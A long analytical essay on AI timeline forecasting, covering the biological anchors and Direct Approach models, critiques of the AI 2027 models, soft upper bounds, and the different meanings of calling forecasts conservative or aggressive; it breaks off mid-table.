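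The next change was much larger. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

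The authors wrote quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

In the group's models, a superhuman coder comes before a superhuman researcher. If the November forecast is right, the discarded medians of 2027 and 2028 will prove more accurate than Lifland's corrected 2030, despite the bug and the missing diminishing returns. A model whose known faults make its dates too early can still be nearly right if other errors push the dates later, or if the world changes faster than its inputs imply.

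### The same forecasters, two answers

Lifland's corrections amount to a few years, but a comparison based on a 2022 forecasting tournament produced a far larger gap. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about existential risks, and some questions concerned algorithmic progress and spending on AI training. Hadshar, writing with the institute, later put the answers to those questions into Epoch's Direct Approach model and kept Epoch's values for everything else, including the computation that TAI requires.

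| Output of Epoch's model | Epoch's default inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

A survey at the end of the tournament asked for the probability of TAI by 2070 directly. Superforecasters gave 3.75% and experts 16%, against the 53% and 65% that the model calculated from their inputs. (A list of caveats in Hadshar's post gives the model's figures as 35% and 46%, which contradicts the post's own tables.)

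The definition of TAI explains part of the gap. The survey's definition required world GDP to rise more than 15% above its previous peak within a year. Respondents' answers rose to 13% and 25% when the question was instead about AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or transform the world to a similar degree. Differences in who responded explain almost none of the gap. Hadshar got 54% and 64% using only the inputs of people who also answered the final survey.

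The direct answers were also inconsistent. Experts gave a 16% chance of such growth by 2070 but only 10% by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at half or more, yet 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Such inconsistent answers are weak evidence, but inconsistency alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 53% and 13%.

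Hadshar's main explanation is that the forecasters would probably have rejected the model. The tournament never asked them how much computation TAI needs, or whether enough computation would produce it. If they thought TAI could arrive only in the way Epoch's model describes, the superforecasters' 13% would mean they gave the model about a one-in-four chance of being right.

The superforecasters' doubt about the model's output is understandable, though not necessarily correct. For the model's inputs, they forecast that spending on the largest training runs would grow by only 6% to 11% a year, whereas Epoch's range, which extended the historical trend, was 34% to 91%. Using Epoch's range would have moved the output even further from what they believed. The model's median of 2065 was not Epoch's view either. Epoch warns that even its default results show what well-informed extrapolation predicts,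 not its authors' all-things-considered views.

### Judgement inside the model

People choose a model's equations and many of its inputs, so its output is less objective than it may look. Kokotajlo recalls changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to the values he thought correct and getting a median of about 2030, some twenty years before hers. A commenter asked why, if the same method can yield either date, he did not admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuition.

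In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the AI 2027 models that turned on the same problem. One version of the model started from software tasks that take a person 15 minutes, which AI systems could then complete 80% of the time. It extended that length until it reached the level it required of a superhuman coder, which Lifland set at ten years and a co-author at six weeks. In a little under half of the simulations, growth accelerated, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. At the central estimate of 4.5 months for the first doubling, the total time for all the doublings is:

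4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

An infinite number of doublings thus fits into less than four years. The physicist pointed out that the curve would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 even if it started at a nanosecond and had to reach a trillion years. The 10% was a judgement based on little data. It was among the inputs that affected the date most, but the original simulations gave it no range of uncertainty. The physicist concluded that the model had very little empirical validation, and that its apparent rigour had helped the scenario to spread.

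Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic $500 and conceded that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical path and that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They also withdrew one argument for accelerating growth. But they saw no way to test every important factor against data, and thought that leaving out the untestable ones would make the forecast worse. They defended the model as the "least bad" available and said that publishing it let other people examine their reasoning. They also argued that someone who ruled out built-in acceleration but accepted the rest of the model would still get more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

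Lifland also acknowledged that he had probably fitted the inputs to his existing beliefs to some extent, and that so many adjustable inputs were a reason to distrust the result. He had hesitated to add a prominent warning because he worried that readers would decide the model was useless. The December 2025 post does include one, which states that only some of the inputs rest on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

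The critic's point matters most when the model's output matches the forecaster's own estimate. If forecasters choose inputs that reproduce what they already believe, the output adds little support for that belief. The AI 2027 model did more than reproduce existing beliefs. It led Kokotajlo to move his AGI median from 2027 to 2028, and corrections to it contributed to Lifland's move from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. But its simulations could not provide the missing evidence for the 10%.

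### Which number a publication gives

Some publications label the two numbers. The AI Futures Project lists "all-things-considered forecasts" separately from "model outputs". Without a label, the wording usually helps tell them apart. "My median is 2032" is an overall estimate, while a date that comes "with median parameters" is a model output, even if the author chose every parameter. "The report predicts 2050" could mean either, and in Cotra's report both numbers are 2050.

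Readers can also look for a passage that explains how the forecaster got from the model's output to their own estimate. Cotra's report has a section called "Translating into views on TAI timelines", and Lifland published a supplement with the adjustments he considered. If a publication describes its calculation in detail but never says whether the authors accept the result, it is safer to assume that the date is only the model's output. When the inputs come from one group and the model from another, as in Hadshar's comparison, the resulting date may be one that neither group believes.

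Readers still need to know who made an overall estimate, when they made it and what conditions they attached. The November forecast excludes a substantial deliberate slowdown, even though it is described as "all-things-considered". These estimates can also be less settled than they look. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* compared their own medians with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but withdrew the comparison after checking the numbers, noting that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

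## Soft bounds: when an estimate is a latest likely date

A forecaster who trusts a timeline model's arithmetic may still expect TAI before the model's median, usually because the model covers only one way of building TAI and someone may find a quicker one. On this reading, the model gives a soft upper bound, a date by which TAI will probably have arrived.

For a whole curve, the exact claim is an inequality. Let M(Y) be the model's cumulative probability for year Y, and T(Y) the true one, meaning the probability that remains after someone has taken everything relevant into account. The model's curve is a soft upper bound on the date if

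T(Y) ≥ M(Y) for every year Y

If the biological anchors curve is such a bound, TAI has at least a 17% chance of arriving by 2036, at least 47% by 2050 and at least 78% by 2100, and the true median is 2052 or earlier. The bound doesn't indicate how much earlier, so the true median could be 2051 or 2028. The bound also has to hold in every year, so a model that overstates the chance of arrival by 2030 isn't a bound on the whole curve, however much it understates the chance by 2080.

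The bound is soft because it allows later dates, whereas a hard upper bound rules them out. *A proposed method for forecasting AI* offers a "reasonable hard upper bound" of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP for training TAI with 2022 algorithms, and a central estimate between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵. Even a hard bound like this can be disputed. Cotra's highest estimate was the 10⁴¹ FLOP of the evolution hypothesis, and *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that this bound "may be vastly understated". One possible gap is that Cotra counted the computation in animals' brains but not the compute needed to simulate their surroundings, which a developer repeating evolution would also have to do. The total would only double if this took about as much compute as running the brains, but simulating a detailed physical world could take far more.

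### From computation to dates

A figure such as 10⁴⁰ FLOP is an upper limit on how much computation TAI needs. To turn it into a limit on the date, we also need a forecast of how much computation developers can afford, and we have to assume that nothing else delays them.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* reduces Cotra's reasoning to two premises: computation is the main bottleneck, and AI developers won't be much less efficient than nature at turning computation into intelligence. If both are true, human-level AI becomes possible no later than when developers can afford as much computation as nature used. The author estimates that the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, taken as 100,000 generations of a million individuals, used between 10³⁵ and 10³⁹ FLOP.

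Suppose nobody ever spends more than $100 billion, the higher of the author's two ceilings, on a training run. At 2020 prices that buys 10²⁸ FLOP. If a dollar buys 35% more computation each year for the rest of the century, the same budget buys about 10³⁸ FLOP in 2100, which is inside the range. If prices level off after a millionfold fall, as Cotra assumed, the budget never buys more than 10³⁴ FLOP, which is below the range. The same bound on computation therefore gives a date this century under the first price assumption but not the second.

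The author assigns no probabilities to these scenarios, because a list seemed to suit an upper bound better than a distribution over years would. The calculation also leaves out algorithmic progress. Today's algorithms suit today's budgets and would waste much of a far larger one, so on this view future improvements mostly make up for that waste.

### The argument from many routes

Cotra made the case for reading her own curve as a bound in a passage that *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes from the last part of her report. It has four premises:

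1. The model covers one route to TAI, which is to train a single very large model with methods like those of 2020.
2. That route would work, given enough computation.
3. The model gives the right probability, for every year, that a developer can afford the route.
4. Once a developer can afford it, someone develops TAI by that route or by a cheaper one.

If all four are true, other routes can only add to the chance of arrival, and the model's probabilities "should be underestimates". Cotra had two kinds of route in mind: many technologies might transform the economy together, without any single system that does everything, or researchers might build one such system on principles unrelated to modern machine learning. Epoch AI calls her question a soft upper bound for the same reason, since training one giant model is an unusually brute-force approach.

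The modelled route can set a latest likely date even if nobody takes it. Similarly, someone who can always catch the six o'clock train will be home by eight, even if a friend drives her instead.

Suppose the modelled route has a 50% chance of producing TAI by some year, and a different route has a 20% chance. TAI fails to arrive by then only if both routes fail. If the routes are independent, the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, so the chance that TAI arrives by then is 60%.

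But the two routes are unlikely to be independent. Cheap chips, large budgets and a good supply of researchers would help both, so the second will tend to succeed in the same futures as the first, where its success doesn't raise the chance that at least one route works. The table keeps the second route's overall chance at 20% and varies only the futures in which it succeeds.

| Second route's chance if the modelled route succeeds | Second route's chance if the modelled route fails | Chance of TAI by either |
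|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 20% (independent) | 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 10% | 55% |
| 40% | 0% | 50% |

In the last row, the alternative works only if the modelled route does too, so it adds nothing and the total stays at 50%. Correlation between the routes makes the model's figure a tighter bound, but it can't bring the total below that figure.

### Would the route work?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, denied that the report's calculation provides even a soft upper bound. In his critique, a dialogue with an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy, he replies that such a bound assumes the architecture can produce human intelligence at all, which he considers "not only tentative but probably false". He suspected that if developers scaled up the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to the size of a brain and trained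 it with existing techniques, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

Unlike correlation, this objection breaks the inequality. Suppose the 50% in the example is only the chance that a developer can afford the modelled route, and the route has a 60% chance of working if they can. The route then has a 30% chance of producing TAI. Adding the independent 20% route gives a total of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%, which is below the model's 50%. The alternative route would need a chance of about 29% to bring the total back to 50%.

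Karnofsky agreed that the exact GPT architecture would probably not be enough. But he thought something close to it was a strong contender, and that by the time developers could afford such extreme brute force, they would also have had decades to improve their methods. He called this modified premise "tentative and probably true". He also complained that most of the critique attacked a claim the report doesn't make, that TAI will actually come from deep learning. Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to come from a method that nobody yet knew how to use. If such a method arrives early, TAI will come before the model's date, which is consistent with treating that date as an upper bound.

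The later record favours Karnofsky on this point, though it doesn't settle it. Astral Codex Ten, looking back in 2026, credits the report with having "nailed the scaling hypothesis", the idea that models keep getting better as developers train them with more computation. But developers have changed their training methods considerably since 2020, so nobody has run the experiment Yudkowsky described. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* maintains that his point about method still stands, and that Cotra got the hard part, how much computation AGI requires, seriously wrong. That error matters less here if her estimate was too high, because it would still be a valid upper bound, though a loose one.

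A loose bound may be of no use to someone who already expects TAI soon. Karnofsky conceded that the report gives people no positive argument for changing their minds if they have short timelines for reasons unrelated to biological anchors. He thought it was useful for people who start from the intuition that TAI is nowhere close. A reader of Yudkowsky's critique similarly argued that many well-read people place AGI in 2100 or later because they treat the brain's computing power as a minimum that machines must reach first. In that reader's view, a carefully researched upper bound gives these people a reason to expect AGI earlier.

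### Data, environments and time

Even if the route works, a developer who can afford the computation may lack something else it needs, so Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of TAI in the near term. Karnofsky thought that suitable training environments might be extremely hard to build for some crucial tasks, and that AI might never learn others by trial and error, however much training a developer could pay for.

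The problem is smaller for tasks with quick feedback. Cotra described how a company might automate customer service calls. It would train a language model on general text and then on transcripts of recorded calls, let it suggest replies during live calls, and improve it with ratings from supervisors and customers. Each call lasts a few minutes, and the company already has the recordings. No comparable archive exists for research projects that take years.

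Long tasks also take a long time to practise. Cotra noted that under the long-horizon hypothesis a model would have to take thousands of steps per second during training, because training at human speed would take too long. At a thousand times human speed, an attempt at a one-year task takes about nine hours. This speedup helps only if everything the model interacts with can run as fast, which rules out tasks that involve biology experiments or conversations with people.

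If such obstacles add a fixed delay between affording the computation and having TAI, the whole curve shifts to the right. With a five-year delay, the probability of TAI by 2036 falls from 17% to 10%, the model's figure for 2031. The original curve could then serve as a bound in 2036 only if other routes to TAI added at least seven points. The same delay lowers the probability for 2100 by no more than about three points. Karnofsky also expected developers to have strong incentives and several decades to deal with whatever bottleneck replaced computation. The upper-bound reading is therefore much easier to defend for the second half of the century than for the 2030s.

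### Why Cotra settled on a central estimate

Cotra accepted the logic of the many-routes argument but didn't rely on it alone to interpret her probabilities. Many of the model's distortions pushed those probabilities up, and after accounting for the distortions, she found it "fairly unclear" whether the probabilities were still underestimates.

She had also included some of the other routes. For each hypothesis she described one concrete path to TAI, often one that needed several things to go right. But when she assigned the probabilities, she assumed a broad range of unknown paths of about the same difficulty. A reader who adds something to her curve for undiscovered methods will count some of them twice. If 5 of the 50 points in the earlier example already stood for the alternative route, adding its full 10 points would give 60% instead of the correct 55%.

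The technical advisers who thought Cotra's probabilities were too low gave more weight to the hypotheses that require less computation and had more confidence in the many-routes argument. According to Karnofsky, Cotra saw her median as structurally likely to be too late, then adjusted in the other direction for several reasons, including a general burden of proof.

### Bounding and pinpointing

Karnofsky preferred not to read the biological anchors model as a central estimate. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he contrasts it with climate models. As he understands them, climate models combine best guesses about each major factor that could raise or lower the temperature. The resulting prediction is uncertain, but it includes everything known to be important. The biological anchors model leaves out factors that people can already identify and that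 will almost certainly matter.

It also describes a single "master run" in which one model learns the hardest tasks by blind trial and error, which Karnofsky didn't expect to happen. He imagined instead that narrow AI systems would prove useful, attract money and attention, and spread through the economy, where they would generate data for training broader systems. Eventually some combination of these systems would automate enough of science and technology to be transformative.

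Even so, he thought the model supported statements about which probabilities were reasonable. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* lists Cotra's late and early variants beside her best guess, and the last column of the table gives the span between the two variants.

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with | Cotra's variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% | 2% to 45% |
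| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | not listed |
| 2100 | about two-thirds | one-third to 90% | 60% to 90% |

He reasoned that developers in 2060 would be "swimming in compute". They could afford to train models ten times the size of the brain, even on tasks where a single attempt takes enormous computation. They would also have had forty years to solve other problems, about as long as had passed between the Apple IIe and his writing. By 2100, a developer could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed, and more time would have passed than between the invention of the programmable digital computer and his writing.

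The case for 2036 was weaker because several uncertain things had to go right. If long-horizon training was necessary, there would hardly be enough computation, and even with enough, fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right data and environments. But profitable applications could attract investment, speeding up improvements and leading to more applications. Karnofsky thought the model somewhat understated the chance of early arrival because it left out this feedback.

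These ranges limit which probabilities are reasonable more than they limit when transformative AI could arrive. A soft upper bound on the arrival date sets a minimum probability that it arrives by a given year, but no maximum. The many-routes argument can only raise that probability, so it can't be why Karnofsky rejects figures above 50% for 2036 or above 90% for 2100. Those maximums come from his general sense of how confident anyone should be about distant events.

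Karnofsky also does not use the model's curve as a minimum. If it were a strict lower bound, no reasonable estimate for 2100 could be below 78%, but he accepts one-third as reasonable and his own estimate is two-thirds. He says he would be "at least mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by 2060, yet he puts the probability of arrival by then at 50%, after a small reduction for the burden of proof. That makes 2060 his median, so "latest likely date" is a loose description of it.

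Informed people have also given estimates well outside Karnofsky's limits. The superforecasters in Hadshar's comparison gave TAI no more than a 13% chance by 2070 under either definition, while Karnofsky had trouble seeing how anyone could go below 25% for 2060. His ranges reflect what one careful reader of the evidence finds hard to believe, and someone who starts from different assumptions needn't accept them.

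This is less of a problem for his own purpose, which was to decide how seriously to take the possibility that AI will make this century the most important in history. The bottom of his range is still a one-in-three chance of TAI by 2100, which is plenty to justify taking that possibility seriously.

### Epoch's Direct Approach

An upper bound can also come from sources other than biology. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much computation a model would need to imitate human work so closely that a trained expert couldn't tell the difference over a long stretch of output. Their answer underlies Epoch's Direct Approach.

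*Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' guide to the method, illustrates the idea with chess. A grandmaster watches an unseen player's moves and judges whether the player is another grandmaster or an AI. Most games finish in under 100 moves. If the judge needs 250 moves to be 90% sure, the AI can play whole games undetected, so it must play about as well as a grandmaster. Its training cost is then an upper bound on the cost of training a grandmaster-level AI, since a less expensive AI might play as well.

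For TAI, Epoch replaces the chess moves with scientific writing, on the view that software is most likely to transform the world by automating science. The link to computation is a scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted to more than 400 language models:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. E is the error even a perfect model would make, because human writing is never fully predictable. The gap L − E therefore measures how much the model's predictions differ from the real pattern of human text, and is roughly the amount of evidence an ideal judge gets from each token.

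Suppose the judge starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure, which means moving from even odds to 9 to 1. That takes about 2.2 units of evidence, the natural logarithm of 9. The judge needs roughly 220 tokens if L − E is 0.01, and roughly 440 if it is 0.005. Halving the gap doubles the length of text over which the model can pass as human, but it takes about 90 times as much computation with Epoch's central values for α and β (0.34 and 0.28).

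Human judges are slower than ideal ones, so Epoch multiplies the number of tokens an ideal judge needs by a "slowdown factor", with a median of about 53. Epoch also has to choose how long the model must escape detection, and it uses a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. An average scientific paper has about 5,600. Both inputs came from polls of Epoch's own staff, and small changes in them have large effects on the estimated computation. The slowdown factor runs from about 10 at its 15th percentile to about 290 at its 85th. Each doubling requires so much more computation that this range alone corresponds to more than nine orders of magnitude.

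The result is an upper bound because an AI system doesn't need to imitate human research perfectly to do science. It may find better ways of doing research than copying people, and could then transform science while its papers were still easy to distinguish from human ones. Developers may also find a cheaper way to automate reasoning than training large models to imitate it, or AI may transform the economy by some means other than science.

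But the bound relies on its own version of the premise that Yudkowsky rejected. It assumes that a model whose output is indistinguishable from a scientist's is as good at science. A judge who only reads papers can't repeat the experiments, and a model might learn to write convincing papers long before it could produce true results. In that case, passing the test would take less computation than doing the science, and the estimate would not be an upper bound. The bound also assumes that the scaling law holds far beyond the models on which DeepMind measured it. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) accounts for these limits by describing the output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on the computation needed for TAI.

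### From a bound to a forecast

To get dates, Epoch first lowered the probability of requirements around or below 10²⁵ FLOP, because developers had already trained a model on about that scale without producing TAI. In July 2023 it made a second adjustment because the method gave an upper bound and the forecast needed a central estimate. It pulled every requirement towards 10²⁵ FLOP by reducing the distance, in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths:

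adjusted exponent = 25 + (5 ÷ 7) × (original exponent − 25)

A requirement of 10³⁹ FLOP becomes 10³⁵, and one of 10³² becomes 10³⁰. Epoch AI explains why it wanted lower values but does not derive the fraction, which appears to be a judgement. The model then runs many simulations of spending, chip prices and algorithms, and calculates the share of simulations in which effective compute exceeds the requirement by each year.

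Epoch's page now gives a median of 2029, with a 57% probability by 2030 and 91% by 2100. Convergence Analysis reported a median of 2033 and 79% by 2100 from the same model in May 2024, and the version Hadshar used had a median of 2036. At least some of the difference probably comes from assumptions about spending rather than about how much computation TAI requires. Epoch's earlier range for annual growth in training spending was 34% to 91%. Epoch raised it in October 2023, and the main text now gives 146% to 246%, although the technical appendix on the same page still describes a distribution centred on 63%.

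Someone who has heard that the Direct Approach gives an upper bound may look at the median of 2029 and conclude that TAI will probably arrive even earlier. That would correct for the bound twice, because Epoch already corrected for it by rescaling.

In 2023, a reader raised the opposite complaint with Barnett, that he was using assumptions suited to an upper bound to produce his overall forecast. The reader said his distribution peaked at about 10³⁵ FLOP, ten orders of magnitude more than GPT-4 had needed, and objected that it assumed training by imitation, which seemed very inefficient. Four orders of magnitude above GPT-4 seemed more reasonable to the reader.

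Barnett replied that the distribution was not his own view. His estimate centred on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. He had reached it by moving the original figures down because they were an upper bound. Epoch's five-sevenths rule has almost the same effect on the reader's 10³⁵. Barnett added that the amounts referred to effective compute, which had grown by perhaps three orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and GPT-4. By that measure, 10³² was a little more than two such increases away.

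Barnett expected TAI to need less computation than the bound implied, yet he still expected it later than any of the medians that Epoch's model has produced. He thought TAI would probably arrive within about 15 years if nothing substantial delayed it. After allowing for regulation, other delays and the chance that the model was wrong, he put his median 20 to 30 years away, in the 2040s or early 2050s.

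## What it means to call a forecast conservative or aggressive

People who read a timeline model as an upper bound often call its dates conservative. The word suggests caution, but forecasters can be cautious about making a bold claim, which favours later dates, or about being caught unprepared, which favours earlier ones.

### Two kinds of caution

Karnofsky uses "conservative" to mean later. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he wrote that he and Cotra both tend to adjust their timelines "in a conservative direction" because of a general burden of proof. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. Karnofsky thought that if he or Cotra had discussed this forecast with Moravec in 1990, they would have chosen a later median, partly because of this tendency to adjust.

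"Conservative" can call for opposite assumptions, as Eliezer Yudkowsky showed with an example in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), quoted in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*. A conservative revenue forecast for a planned toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.

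The essay argues that people who see themselves only as careful predictors will play down extreme outcomes and so encourage others to take larger risks. A commenter objected that preparing for an AI that invents nanotechnology is like designing a bridge in case it multiplies traffic a million times. The author replied that real engineering caution would cover even one-in-a-thousand risks. The essay argues only that people who give an outcome a one-in-ten chance should act as if they believed it.

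The engineer can plan for 10,000 vehicles without believing that many will come, and someone preparing for TAI can likewise accept a forecast and still plan for a date earlier than its median. The biological anchors model gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2031 and a median of 2052. A government that will accept no more than a 10% risk of being unprepared therefore has to be ready by 2031, even if it agrees with the median.

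Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes the engineer's approach. It treats a broad range of dates as plausible, including dates before 2030, and concludes that developers need safety measures they can put in place at any time.

To avoid the ambiguity, we can describe a model by the direction of its error. A model is late-biased in a given year if its cumulative probability of TAI is lower than the true one, and early-biased if it is higher. A soft upper bound on the date is a curve that isn't early-biased in any year. "Underestimate" can mislead in the same way as "conservative", because a model that underestimates the probability of TAI overestimates how long it will take.

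### Early-biased at first, late-biased later

One model can be aggressive for some dates and conservative for others. Cotra expected hers to overestimate the probability of TAI in the near term (e.g. 2025) and underestimate it in the long term (e.g. 2075).

If she was right, the model's curve crosses the true curve between those dates. The table compares the model's published probabilities with two invented versions of the true curve. Probability grows evenly between the years shown.

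| | Model | True curve, crossing about 2044 | True curve, crossing about 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2030 | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| TAI by 2036 | 17% | 11% | 9% |
| TAI by 2050 | 47% | 52% | 42% |
| TAI by 2100 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Median date | 2052 | 2049 | 2059 |

The true median is earlier than the model's if the curves cross before 2052, and later if they cross after it. If they cross in 2052, the model's median is right even though its probabilities for almost every other year are wrong. This may partly explain why Cotra could expect two opposite errors and still treat her curve as a rough central estimate.

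Both tails shrink wherever the crossing is. The date by which TAI has a 10% cumulative probability of arriving moves from 2031 to 2035 or 2036, and the probability that TAI arrives after 2100, or never arrives, drops from 22% to 12%. Correcting the model by moving every date the same number of years would fix one tail and make the other worse.

### What makes a model late-biased

A model that covers only one route to TAI is biased toward late dates if a cheaper route exists. It can also be biased toward late dates because it ignores how AI helps AI research. Cotra's model assumes that algorithms and chips improve at the same pace however capable AI becomes. Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, replaced that assumption in the model he introduces in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.

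In Davidson's model, companies invest more as AI becomes more useful, and AI systems gradually take over research tasks. He measures the time from when AI can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it can perform all of them. His best guess is that reaching the second point requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching the first.

Davidson expects that by the time AI can perform 20% of the tasks in the economy, it will have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research. He estimates that this would make research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. Faster research produces better AI, which automates more tasks, and in his simulations this feedback shortens the whole transition by a factor of about two and a half. He expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during the transition, and possibly a hundredfold. A ten-thousandfold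 gap in effective compute takes almost six years to close at the lower rate and two at the higher.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that with Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040, 12 years before Cotra's median for TAI. The feedback doesn't account for the whole difference, because Davidson also let investment respond to progress, made many smaller changes and forecast a different milestone, AI that can perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

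Davidson suggested another reason for earlier dates that neither model fully includes. If nobody can train AGI by about 2035, developers will by then have enough computation to run hundreds of millions of copies of their best systems. They could use it to let weaker systems try a problem many times or reason for longer, and so automate AI research sooner. He thought this alone could easily bring AGI forward by about five years.

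Davidson calls the 1.3-fold speed-up conservative and puts the chance of a smaller effect at about 15%. He calls the 1.8-fold speed-up somewhat aggressive and puts the chance of a larger effect at about 30%. These probabilities show whether each label means the estimate is probably too low or too high, and how cautious the estimate is.

It isn't always obvious whether an assumption makes a forecast more conservative or more aggressive. In Davidson's model, assuming a gradual transition to AGI leads to an earlier date, even though that assumption may sound more cautious. If AGI is equally hard to build in both cases, shortening the transition by two years delays AGI by about three. In a short transition, AI becomes good enough to speed up research only shortly before AGI, so it has less time to help.

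### What makes a model early-biased

Lifland's concern about training data would make a model early-biased, since developers with plenty of computation may not have enough data to use it well. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that models also overlook lead times, the delays between planning an AI project and deploying the result. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in computing power at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They will probably fund smaller steps and check the returns after each. But each step takes longer than the last:

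| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

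Epoch estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion of computing hardware, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

Epoch was confident of the direction but much less confident of the size. It raised the possibility that lead times grow by only four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", although its headline estimate is a year. Investors might also learn to predict returns before deployment and so not have to wait. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. A government determined to build quickly could shorten other projects too.

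The argument affects a company's total stock of computing power sooner than its training runs. Epoch thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. The argument is also a stronger objection to a model that extends recent growth than to Cotra's, in which spending on the largest run grows only about 41% a year, doubling every two years.

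Regulation and deliberate pauses can delay TAI as well. Davidson thought people might become more worried about the risks once AI could do a fifth of cognitive work, and choose to slow down. Leaving out such delays biases a forecast toward early dates, unless the forecast is conditional on no deliberate slowdown.

### Structure, parameters and milestones

Most of these biases are structural, meaning the model's equations leave something out or connect its parts wrongly. A parameter bias comes from a wrong number in an otherwise adequate equation. Running the model with many different inputs shows how much parameter errors could matter, but it can't reveal a structural error, because every run uses the same equations.

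Changing only a model's parameters can move its forecast by many years. In a comment on Davidson's post, Kokotajlo kept the model's structure but cut the computation needed for AGI from 10³⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. He also suggested doubling the returns to software research and reducing the ten-thousandfold gap to a hundredfold one. With all three changes, what he called the singularity came in mid-2028. That is about 12 years earlier than Davidson's 2040, a shift roughly as large as the gap between Davidson's date and Cotra's 2052.

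Forecasts often contain both kinds of error. The AI Futures Project's new model predicts a superhuman coder five years later than its previous model did. About three of those years came from changes to the model's structure and two from new estimates of the inputs.

A model can also be right about its own milestone but mislead someone interested in a different one. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. But he expected companies to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%, assuming the AI does what people want. Workers would resist being replaced, and people would be wary of handing over decisions. His AGI date is therefore biased early as a forecast of when the whole economy will be transformed.

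In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast dates for automating all tasks and automating all occupations were more than 60 years apart, which shows how large this effect can be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, notes that the date for tasks had moved 13 years earlier since the previous year's survey, while the date for occupations had moved 48 years earlier. Treating one milestone as a stand-in for the other can introduce a larger error than any of the structural biases above.

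### Why a list of biases doesn't give the direction

Davidson's post lists reasons he had come to expect AGI earlier than he did a few years before, including rising investment, AI's help with research, spare computation and faster progress in algorithms. Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's report and offered five independent arguments for a later median than the report's. Davidson encouraged him to publish them.

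Every item on both lists could be correct. Anyone who looks for reasons to expect earlier or later dates will find some. The number of reasons shows little about the net error, because one large bias can outweigh five small ones. A model's inputs may also already reflect some of the items.

Even if we know the size of each effect, we can't always add them. Suppose TAI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold each year. TAI is then four years away.

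| Correction | Time until TAI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | – |
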